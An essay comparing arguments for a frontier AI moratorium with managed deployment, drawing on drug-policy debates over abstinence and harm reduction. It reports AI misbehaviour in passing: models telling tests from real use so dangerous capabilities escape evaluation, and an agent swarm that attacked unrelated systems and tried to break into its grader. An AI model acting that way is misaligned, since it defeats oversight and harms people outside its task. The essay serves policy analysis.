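# Moratorium or managed deployment of frontier AI, compared with abstinence and harm reduction in drug policy

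## The two disputes and the evidence they use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. People who think that work could do serious damage disagree about what to do. Some want a moratorium, a halt to developing AI beyond some level. A pause is a moratorium intended to be temporary, and a conditional pause starts or ends when a stated condition holds, such as a dangerous test result or the failure of rivals to stop. Others want managed deployment, in which companies keep developing and offering models, with testing, safeguards, monitoring and a power to withdraw a model. One of its tools is staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and runs checks between them. Pacing would slow the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

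Drug policy went through a dispute similar in form. An abstinence-based policy helps people in order to get them to stop using a drug, or helps them only if they stop. Harm reduction tries to reduce the damage from drug use whether or not people stop. Prohibition is a law against making, selling or possessing something, and it applies to a whole society, while abstinence is one person's conduct. A country can combine prohibition with harm reduction, for example by banning heroin while its clinics hand out clean needles.

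Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, have already applied to AI regulation the principle that a practical measure which reduces harm may be preferable to an ideal one that faces obstacles. Drug policy mainly offers evidence, however, because researchers have run randomised trials on parts of the drug dispute, while nobody has run one on an AI moratorium.

### From training to released weights

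A frontier model passes through several stages, and the proposals act on different ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as two steps. In pre-training, the developer feeds a network enormous amounts of text, images or other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and rewards, testing it between rounds until it meets its specification.

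The company's own staff usually come next. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will run first inside the companies that build them. Internal use also tends to be less restricted than public use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers or change production systems. A public chatbot can do neither. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use as an open question.

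The AI company Anthropic gave its staff an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview fifteen weeks before the public could use a model of the same class. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs of strong capabilities during training led the company to hold a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before wide internal use. It had never done this before. Staff got the early version on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and in April Anthropic offered it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain risky requests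 about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Vetted users received Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

Some developers go further and release the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek with R1. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. Developers cannot undo this release. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take a model down, but copies remain elsewhere, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

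The table sets the stages against the three proposals. Individual plans draw the lines somewhat differently.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Moratorium | Pacing | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody yet | Forbids training beyond the chosen level | Delays or limits the next training run | No hold |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Stops use that helps build a model beyond that level | Slows that use | A hold only if the developer adds a check here |
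| Limited access | Chosen outsiders | Leaves models below the level alone | No direct effect | Decides who gets in and after which tests |
| Public access | Anyone, through the developer's servers | Leaves models below the level alone | No direct effect | Opens after more checks; the developer can still close it |
| Release of the weights | Anyone, on their own machines | Leaves models below the level alone | No direct effect | The last step, which nobody can undo |

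Checks between release steps are in the right place if the danger comes from outsiders misusing a finished model, but they come late if it comes from the model's behaviour inside the company or from its use in building a stronger successor. Release decisions already take this last risk into account. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, which is compressing two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model.

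### How harm reduction arose

For much of the twentieth century, doctors in the United States had little to offer people dependent on heroin except withdrawal. Kleber (2008), in *Methadone Maintenance 4 Decades Later*, recounts that clinics once supplied heroin or morphine legally, but were judged failures because their patients did not become abstinent. All of them had closed by 1923. Federal agencies interpreted the Harrison Act of 1914 as forbidding such prescribing. Between 1919 and 1935, prosecutors indicted about 25,000 physicians under the act, and a tenth of those went to prison. Most doctors avoided treating addiction for the next four decades.

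Vincent Dole, an internist, and Marie Nyswander, a psychiatrist, broke with this in New York. They gave patients methadone, an opioid that holds off withdrawal for 24 to 36 hours, so one dose a day is enough. Prescribing it long-term is called maintenance treatment. Dole and Nyswander (1965), in *A medical treatment for diacetylmorphine (heroin) addiction*, reported on 22 men. Methadone relieved their craving and blocked the effect of an ordinary street dose of heroin. With a programme of social support as well, men went back to school, found jobs and made up with their families. The study was small and had no control group, and half the men had been under observation for three months or less.

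Two years later the programme had admitted 304 patients. Dole and Nyswander (1967), in *Heroin Addiction*, reported that 91% had stayed, and that about 70% of those with six months or more in treatment had a job or a place in school. The programme had admitted only applicants aged 20 to 40 who had injected for at least four years, had no psychosis or serious illness, and were not coming under a court's orders. Dole and Nyswander looked for signs that their patients were exceptional and found none, and they argued that with so many doing well the question had lost its practical importance. That is a reasonable ground for continuing a programme, but a weaker one for saying how much of the improvement methadone caused.

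They also saw why the argument with their critics remained unresolved. They counted a patient as a success if he lived as an ordinary citizen, while other groups counted only total abstinence. They wrote that "this confusion of goals has barred effective comparison of treatment results."

HIV made harm reduction urgent. Des Jarlais (2017), in *Harm reduction in the USA*, says that most scientists studying drug problems from the 1950s through the 1980s believed total abstinence was the only solution. When antibody tests became available in 1984–1985, they showed that HIV had already infected half of the people who injected drugs in New York City.

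Amsterdam had begun earlier, for other reasons. *Lessons learned from the Amsterdam Cohort Studies among people who use drugs* (van Santen, Coutinho and colleagues, 2021) traces the city's methadone buses to 1979, when health workers wanted to reach people whom doctors and clinics were missing. The buses had no waiting list and did not ask anyone to stop using heroin. In 1983 a central pharmacy stopped selling cheap injecting equipment, and a drug users' organisation, fearing an outbreak of hepatitis B, proposed handing out free needles. The health service worried about used needles in the street, so the two agreed on an exchange, which opened in 1984 and was the first in the world. Among the first 308 drug users in a study that began the next year, 28% of those without AIDS-related symptoms carried HIV antibodies, although many people had assumed the exchange would keep HIV out. The city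 expanded the exchange from 100,000 needles and syringes in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988.

In Merseyside, the region around Liverpool, health officials tried to act before HIV spread. Shapiro's *Guerrilla public health* describes a needle exchange that started in 1986 in a toilet next to the drug treatment service. Handing out needles was technically illegal, but the head of the drugs squad agreed not to arrest people for carrying them, and the local newspaper agreed to hold the story for six weeks. About 300 people who had never been in contact with a drug service came in the first few weeks. In 1988 the British government's drug advisers declared that stopping the spread of HIV mattered more than getting people off drugs.

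That year, by contrast, a US funding bill barred federal money for needle exchanges until the health secretary found them "safe and effective". As Des Jarlais points out, the government was also refusing to fund the research that could have shown this, and private foundations paid for much of the early work.

### What abstinence-based programmes aim at

Abstinence treatment aims for a person who no longer needs the drug. Many of its supporters see dependence itself as the harm, or a large part of it, and a patient who works and stays out of trouble on methadone still cannot go two days without an opioid. Kleber records the standard complaint that maintenance swaps one addiction for another. Critics also raised safety concerns, since methadone can kill by overdose, particularly in new patients, and some of it leaks out of clinics for illicit use. Others held that people take heroin because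 of their character or a wish to escape their circumstances, and that medication only covers up the underlying problem. Advocates of social and psychological programmes feared that a cheap daily dose would let everyone else stop worrying about poverty.

Some people directly affected by drugs also objected to harm reduction. Van Santen and colleagues report that when Dutch scientists presented needle exchange at an American conference in 1986, some of the opposition came from representatives of African American communities hit hard by heroin, who feared that the Dutch approach would increase drug use. Patients and their families also often dislike the idea of lifelong treatment. The main difficulty for the abstinence view is that people commonly relapse after withdrawal.

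Abstinence and harm reduction overlap in practice. Amsterdam ran abstinence programmes for people who wanted to quit alongside clinics that tolerated continued use, and people could move between them. *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk*, a study of the same city, describes ending drug use as the ultimate goal of harm reduction and limiting the damage as the policy until then.

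### What a randomised trial can show

To test whether methadone maintenance prevents HIV infection better than withdrawal treatment, researchers could recruit 400 people and have a computer randomly assign 200 to methadone and 200 to a control group that gets withdrawal treatment. Because neither doctors nor patients choose the treatment, the groups differ at the start only by chance in motivation, housing, how often people inject, and even traits nobody thought to measure. If more people in one group later become infected, either the treatment or chance caused the difference.

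The choice of control group determines which question a trial can answer. A trial that compares methadone with a waiting list can't show whether methadone works better than a good abstinence programme. The researchers must also name an endpoint in advance, the outcome by which they will judge success or failure. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report the most flattering. Confusion about the goals of treatment matters here too, because the choice of endpoint can decide the result, and no trial can establish which endpoint is most important. If the endpoint is abstinence from all opioids, every methadone patient fails by definition, though maintenance could still prove better at preventing HIV infection or death.

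Say that after two years 20 people in the methadone group (10%) and 36 in the control group (18%) have HIV. The difference is 8 percentage points. To allow for luck, statisticians put a confidence interval around it:

difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two infection rates and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups. This gives roughly 1 to 15 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect. With 50 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about −6 to 22, which is compatible with methadone doing harm and also with a large benefit. A small trial that "finds no difference" has often found very little of anything.

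Many comparisons go wrong in how they handle dropouts. If 40 of the 200 methadone patients leave early, and 12 of the group's 20 infections occur among them, an analyst who leaves them out gets 8 infections in 160 people, or 5%, and the apparent benefit grows from 8 points to 13. But the people who stayed were probably steadier to begin with. Careful researchers therefore analyse everyone in the group the computer assigned them to, whatever they did afterwards. This measures the effect of offering the treatment, which is usually what a policymaker needs to know.

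Some measures also affect people who never sign up. A needle exchange may protect people who have never visited it, including those in the control group, because fewer infected needles circulate. Researchers can address this by randomly choosing which towns get an exchange, instead of assigning individuals. The results are then much less precise, because people in the same town resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per town and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 towns of 500 people and a ρ of only 0.01, 10,000 participants provide about as much information as 1,700 assigned individually.

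Without random assignment, people choose which group they join, and existing differences between the groups can be mistaken for effects of the intervention. Van Santen and colleagues give an example from Amsterdam in 1989–1990, where injectors who got nearly all their needles from the exchange injected more often than other injectors. The more likely explanation is that people who inject more need more needles, not that free needles encourage injecting. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but not reliably for those they haven't.

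AI developers currently use a different type of evidence to decide on access. Before Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public, it relied on safety evaluations and on deliberate attacks by testers inside and outside the company, according to Axios. Such tests measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but they do not compare harm among people who have access with harm among similar people who do not. The tests have also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

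## The case for a moratorium

If models can recognise tests, any plan to release them carefully has a serious problem. Supporters of a moratorium think that even good tests might not show that a much more capable system is safe, and that people might not survive a mistake to learn from it. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything and that nobody could correct if it pursued goals of its own.

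In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. The request was modest by the standards of 2026, when some campaigners want a halt lasting decades.

### Why slowing down might not help

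Aaron Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that a superintelligence threatens everyone, wherever it is built. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to its development. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies, he argues, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too, so he sees no point in racing to build one.

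Nobody has measured how likely that is, but some AI researchers share the campaigners' fear. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. These estimates are opinions and could be wrong. Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored that post, though Decker says this has no bearing on his views.

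The second argument for a moratorium is that developers cannot yet prove that dangerously capable models are safe. Under one popular plan, a company must present a safety case, an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if outside auditors are unconvinced. Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

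The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow down, but Häggström says the driver has to stop the car. Scher used almost the same comparison a year earlier to explain why he wants to halt now instead of going on to the edge.

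Let F(c) be the probability that the fatal level of capability is at or below c. A developer who reaches level c runs a risk of F(c), regardless of how fast they get there. Slowing down therefore only delays the catastrophe, unless people use the extra time to find out where the fatal level is, raise it by making systems safer, or agree to stop below it. People who favour pacing expect to do some of these things, so Häggström's analogy of driving in fog is less decisive than Häggström suggests. The disagreement is mainly about how much a given delay would improve safety. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that a year or two of research will not be enough. Lifland and Westover both write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

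Westover adds that the plan can fail even when the danger is easy to see. A company may still stop too late if its means of stopping work less well than expected. A company close to a dangerous model also has something worth stealing, and a thief can run the model even if the company never does.

Häggström lost patience over Amodei's promise that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, so the waits would total 84 days. Lifland's modelling suggests a smaller effect, with the wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland still welcomes the promise, partly because it gives the company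 practice at waiting.

### A treaty, a national halt, or one company stopping

Most people who want a moratorium would prefer a global one. Scher and his colleagues have drafted a sixteen-article treaty that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries would move their AI chips to sites the agency could monitor. Companies could still run finished models and do small experiments.

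Scher allows this because, as far as he knew in August 2025, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. He says the line between what is allowed and what is banned has to move once somebody has. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview suggests that such a model may already exist, at least for hacking, so a treaty drafted today might have to restrict the use of some existing models as well as the training of new ones.

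The draft would also ban AI research itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this idea in *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a single 2017 paper described the algorithm behind today's language models, and they argue that a few more advances like it could let people train dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware. Governments would then need far more intrusive controls, which would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, but they guess that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter about 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest. They offer no data for that figure. Scher lists checking compliance with the research ban among the weak points of his plan.

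ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to prohibit superintelligence without first restricting data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argue that if the United States banned new data centres, companies would move abroad or spend the money on better algorithms for the centres they already have. They cite an estimate that training a model equivalent to GPT-2 now costs about $73, down from perhaps $43,000 originally. Better chips account for part of that drop, but limiting data centres would not have stopped it.

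Leahy and Alfour also call a data-centre ban unilateral disarmament. They want a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to stop before the others. But they would support a country that banned superintelligence on its own because, they argue, an uncontrollable system threatens the government that hosts it. They say chips and current models are different because armies, scientists and businesses rely on them. This distinction is hard to apply because a government that bans superintelligence must forbid some training runs before anyone knows what they will produce, and nobody can say exactly at what point training runs become dangerous.

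Other supporters would start with one country. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told a New York conference in November 2026 that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks now wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. It would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the pause to make them more secure. Max Hodak, a founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing the pause would require a surveillance state.

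Westover suggests narrower restrictions as a stopgap. A government could forbid companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or limit the computing power they use for that research, possibly to zero. Since AI now helps to build AI, either rule would slow the development of the next generation without taking current models away from the public.

A company could also stop even if its rivals didn't. Any of these halts can be conditional. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Leahy and Alfour, by contrast, think countries must agree before they give anything up.

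### The dispute over stopping alone

Alexander wants a global pause, ideally one lasting decades, but he started the sharpest recent dispute among people who want AI development to stop. At the end of October 2026, Alexander (2026) attacked a position he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" in *Against SURA*. He says its supporters think a company worried about alignment, or whether AI behaves as intended, must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue. By his account, they also think that worried employees, including safety researchers, should quit, and that worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others race on. Alexander objects that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

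Alexander has a fallback, which he calls Plan C. The worried companies would keep a lead over the others, then pause together near the brink of superintelligence for as long as the lead lasted, perhaps two months or six. They would spend that time on alignment research, using AI far better than today's, and release a system they hoped was safe just before their rivals caught up. Alexander admits that this is dangerous, but he can't think of much that would be better if no global pause comes in time. Companies that stop now, or lose their most worried employees, give up this fallback. Decker agrees, and argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take greater risks.

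Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied at length within days in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He concedes what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many good futures involve some version of the fallback. He doubts that a few more resignations or louder calls to stop would ruin the fallback. It would suffer if every worried person left, he says, but nobody is choosing between everyone leaving and everyone staying. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C, though he is unsure. He also thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look.

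The value of the fallback depends on the size of the lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months. Both estimates can be right, because Alexander measures the lead from the first company that would not join the pause. If OpenAI joined, the relevant gap might be the one to China, but if it refused, Anthropic could have almost no time to pause. So Plan C also requires rivals to cooperate when they would gain most by defecting.

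In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale research on new capabilities too. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and then invites other companies and governments to help tighten it. The staff move to alignment work and products, so nobody has to be fired. If this does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

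This answers much of the objection about surrender. A company that stopped for three months and found no followers would lose some of its lead, but it would keep its staff, models and income. Irving also disputes that a mutual promise is easier to get than a pause. Companies that promise to stop if others do must later act on ambiguous evidence about what the others are doing, which companies seldom do. His own plan has a milder form of this problem, since the company has to decide when its rivals have failed to follow, but it starts with a pause everyone can see. Westover makes the related point that a company's promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe, while giving up something now shows that the company means it.

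Häggström does hold the view Alexander criticizes. He says outright that he is pro-SURA, and that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so.

### Is it wrong whatever others do?

With the word "unconditionally", Häggström shifts the argument from results to duty. Alexander and Irving mostly ask which course makes catastrophe least likely. By that standard, a careful company may do good by staying in the race if it expects reckless rivals to build superintelligence anyway. But rivals' plans are no excuse to someone who thinks there is a duty not to build something that may kill everyone. Mowshowitz doesn't consider himself a deontologist, someone who judges acts more by duties and rules than by results, but he thinks building such a thing looks wrong by deontological standards.

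Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, reaches a similar conclusion from the Golden Rule and Kant. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks what would happen if everyone behaved as Plan C recommends. Each group that thought of itself as the responsible one would race to beat the others. He finds the plan wiser in tone than an openly nationalist call to win the AI race, but the same in practice.

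Alexander answered that he had always put mutual agreement first, but that he rejects surrender by the better side once agreement has failed. In his reply, which Ben Pace quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he says that war is evil but that he would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army. He also would not ask a country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

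In another comparison, Pace imagines drug cartels in Mexico arming to overthrow the government, while a second group arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace clearly thinks that if the government breaks up the cartels' plot, it should arrest the second group's members too rather than reward them.

The analogies differ because Ukraine's army does not put all of humanity at risk by fighting, while the second militia is itself attempting a coup. Which comparison fits depends on how much safer a careful company would make superintelligence. If a reckless company would have a 50% chance of killing everyone and a careful one 5%, many people would want the careful one to build it first, provided somebody was certain to build it. If the figures were 50% and 45%, the careful company's good intentions would matter little.

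Someone who accepts the duty can reply that nobody may impose even a 5% risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it. But they must then say how much risk triggers the duty, since almost any powerful technology carries a tiny chance of disaster. Häggström avoids setting a threshold by describing a company already on track to destroy the world, which assumes that the risk is high. People who think the risk is far lower could accept his principle but deny that it applies to Anthropic.

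### Could a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, raised a different objection in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He thought campaigning for a pause might well produce an indefinite one, which would be much worse than a short one. The worry is plausible because some supporters want an indefinite pause. Hendrycks calls his own proposal indefinite, and Alexander's preferred plan includes the option to strengthen a pause so that it can last indefinitely.

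A pause might also become permanent by accident. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) attributes recent progress largely to huge investment that depends on momentum. In this view, a pause would frighten investors, the money would go elsewhere, and restarting would be hard. Only the steady improvement of computer chips would remain to drive progress. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

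The strongest reply to the worry that a moratorium would become permanent comes from Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*. Grace, who also led the survey that Alexander cites, compares the objection to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out for fear of never being warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. She suspects that those who worry about permanence trust the present generation, but not later ones, to choose well. She also thinks regulating too much would do very little harm compared with regulating too little.

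Grace explains why people would still want AI after a pause, which doesn't quite answer wolajacy's point about money. But wolajacy's account allows for a restart. If chips keep improving, training gets cheaper, and a project that needs enormous investment today would need less in twenty years. The result would be closer to a long delay than a permanent end, though the delay would still seriously harm anyone whom AI might have cured in the meantime.

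Both sides are weighing the same four quantities. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a pause, r the chance after a pause that ends, and q the chance that the pause never ends. Let k be the loss from never building superintelligence, as a fraction of the loss from catastrophe. Leaving aside the cost of the delay itself, a pause is better when

qk + (1 − q)r < p

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from p = 20% to r = 10%. If never building superintelligence were as bad as catastrophe (k = 1), the pause would be worth it only if q, its chance of becoming permanent, were below about 11%. If it were half as bad, the limit would be 25%. If it were a tenth as bad, the pause would be worth it even if it were certain to be permanent. Grace thinks that q and k are both small, whereas wolajacy thinks they are large. The quality of the pause also matters,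 because if researchers learned nothing during it, r would equal p and there would be little reason to accept any risk of permanence.

Supporters could reduce q by saying in advance what would end the pause. Lifland wants to hold back dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely, and Westover wants a ban to last until there is a science of doing so. Neither condition includes a date. Westover's own objection to safety cases, that nobody yet knows what would show a powerful model is safe, also applies to both conditions. If that is right, supporters can't yet say which result should end the pause.

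## The case for managed deployment and the record of staged release

Supporters of managed deployment doubt that researchers can learn to make powerful AI safe without building it. They argue that other people will build it anyway, that its benefits are large, that its dangers depend on how developers build it, and that researchers learn things from real systems that nobody could have worked out beforehand. Dario Amodei made this case in two essays in September and November 2026. He can act on it as Anthropic's chief executive, so readers can compare his argument with what his company has done.

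### Why Amodei opposes a halt

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states counts against a halt in one country, but a global halt would bind those states too. So a lot depends on whether a global halt is feasible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Scher, who helped draft a treaty, wants the same governments to agree on much more. On this point they disagree largely about what diplomacy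 can achieve, and neither has much evidence to test a forecast against.

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the timing, each year of delay would lead to a great many preventable deaths. But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) notes that new drugs must go through clinical trials that take years, so faster discovery may not bring cures much sooner unless testing also gets faster. By the same reasoning, a one-year pause in AI might delay cures by less than a year.

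Most of Amodei's case rests on the claim that people can build AI safely. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and tests. The danger of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. He says the risks can become very small if developers make the right choices.

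Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But Amodei's argument requires safeguards to do the same for much more capable systems, so it also faces Westover's objection that nobody knows how to show such a system is safe.

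The earlier inequality for a pause can include this disagreement. There, r was the risk after a pause that ends, q the chance that the pause never ends, and k how bad that would be compared with catastrophe. Let m be the risk under managed deployment and d the cost of the delay, on the same scale. Managed deployment is better when

m < qk + (1 − q)r + d

Suppose that a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, that it has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, that permanence would be half as bad as catastrophe, and that the delay itself does no harm. The right-hand side is then 14%. Continuing would be better than pausing if careful development could cut the risk to 12%, but not if it could cut it only to 17%. Amodei thinks m can be close to zero. The figures are invented, but they show that his case can hold even if managed deployment is slightly less safe than a pause.

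He also thinks a careful company makes its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but thinks Anthropic's own standard is far too low, so raising every company to it would achieve too little to justify joining the race.

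### Learning from real systems

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

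An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, helped to change Amodei's mind. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

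This is good evidence that people learn things from real systems that they don't learn from argument. Researchers had warned for years that agents might attack their graders, but Amodei called for slowing down only after he had seen it happen. It also shows that learning this way is risky, since the failure was unplanned and did little harm only because the agents were not very capable.

The argument from learning doesn't clearly favour building the next model, though. Researchers could go on studying today's models throughout a pause on large training runs. To justify building successors, Amodei needs to add that researchers will eventually have little left to learn from existing models, and can then find the next model's problems only by building it. That's plausible, given how little he thinks researchers could have learned from the models of 2023. But it also means that each new model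 may be dangerous in ways that developers discover only after they have built it. Someone who believes this should want each model to be only a small step beyond the last, with a long wait before the next.

### Politics and institutions

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, opposes a pause for political reasons. In *Press Play To Continue*, he asks people who care mainly about preventing catastrophe to consider which pause they would actually get. He wrote it just after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres.

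Leicht thinks the present situation is unusually fortunate. Progress needs huge data centres, so governments can see who is at the frontier. Several private companies compete there, instead of one monopolist or a government, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If the United States alone stopped, he argues, chips, money and talent would eventually gather elsewhere, and all of these advantages might be lost.

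Advocates of a pause know this, which is why most of them want a treaty. Leicht answers that the coalition able to pass a pause in Congress would not wait for one. It would include people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, all of whom have more influence than people worried about extinction. Politicians facing an election would pass the domestic ban, claim victory and leave the treaty for later. Leicht considers a domestic ban without a treaty worse than no pause.

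This is a prediction about American politics, but Leahy and Alfour, who want a ban, share part of it. They also reject a data-centre ban because companies would move abroad. The prediction applies less to Lifland's plan, in which the United States would pause first and resume if talks with China failed. Even under that plan, politicians would have to restart work after winning votes by stopping it.

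Instead, Leicht would begin with rules on transparency, safety reporting and whistleblowers. Governments would then build up a closely supervised market for independent assessment of AI companies and use its findings to choose narrow interventions. By November he had become more open to slowing AI down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht still considers a pause a blunder, but he expects Congress or the president to try to slow AI soon, with or without a deal with China. He says they will use a blunt method, such as shutting a laboratory, if nobody has prepared a good one. He thinks pacing might even protect the industry, because a drastic crackdown is most likely if AI moves so fast that it frightens politicians.

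Kapoor and colleagues focus more on how institutions adapt to AI than on how fast it improves. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences that includes alignment. They say the most neglected of these is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics treat slowing capabilities as the main way to keep society safe.

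They also doubt that AI is close to doing research by itself. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. AI could still greatly speed up research that people direct, and this result does not show that such a speed-up would be harmless.

Resilience works well against misuse, where a society can see many small attacks and strengthen its defences after each one. It works much less well against a system that could defeat those defences all at once, so Kapoor and colleagues' position depends on their view that organisations and institutions will slow down even a very capable AI.

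### Five rules and a 14-day wait

Amodei's November essay turns his general case into proposals for legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them, they are:

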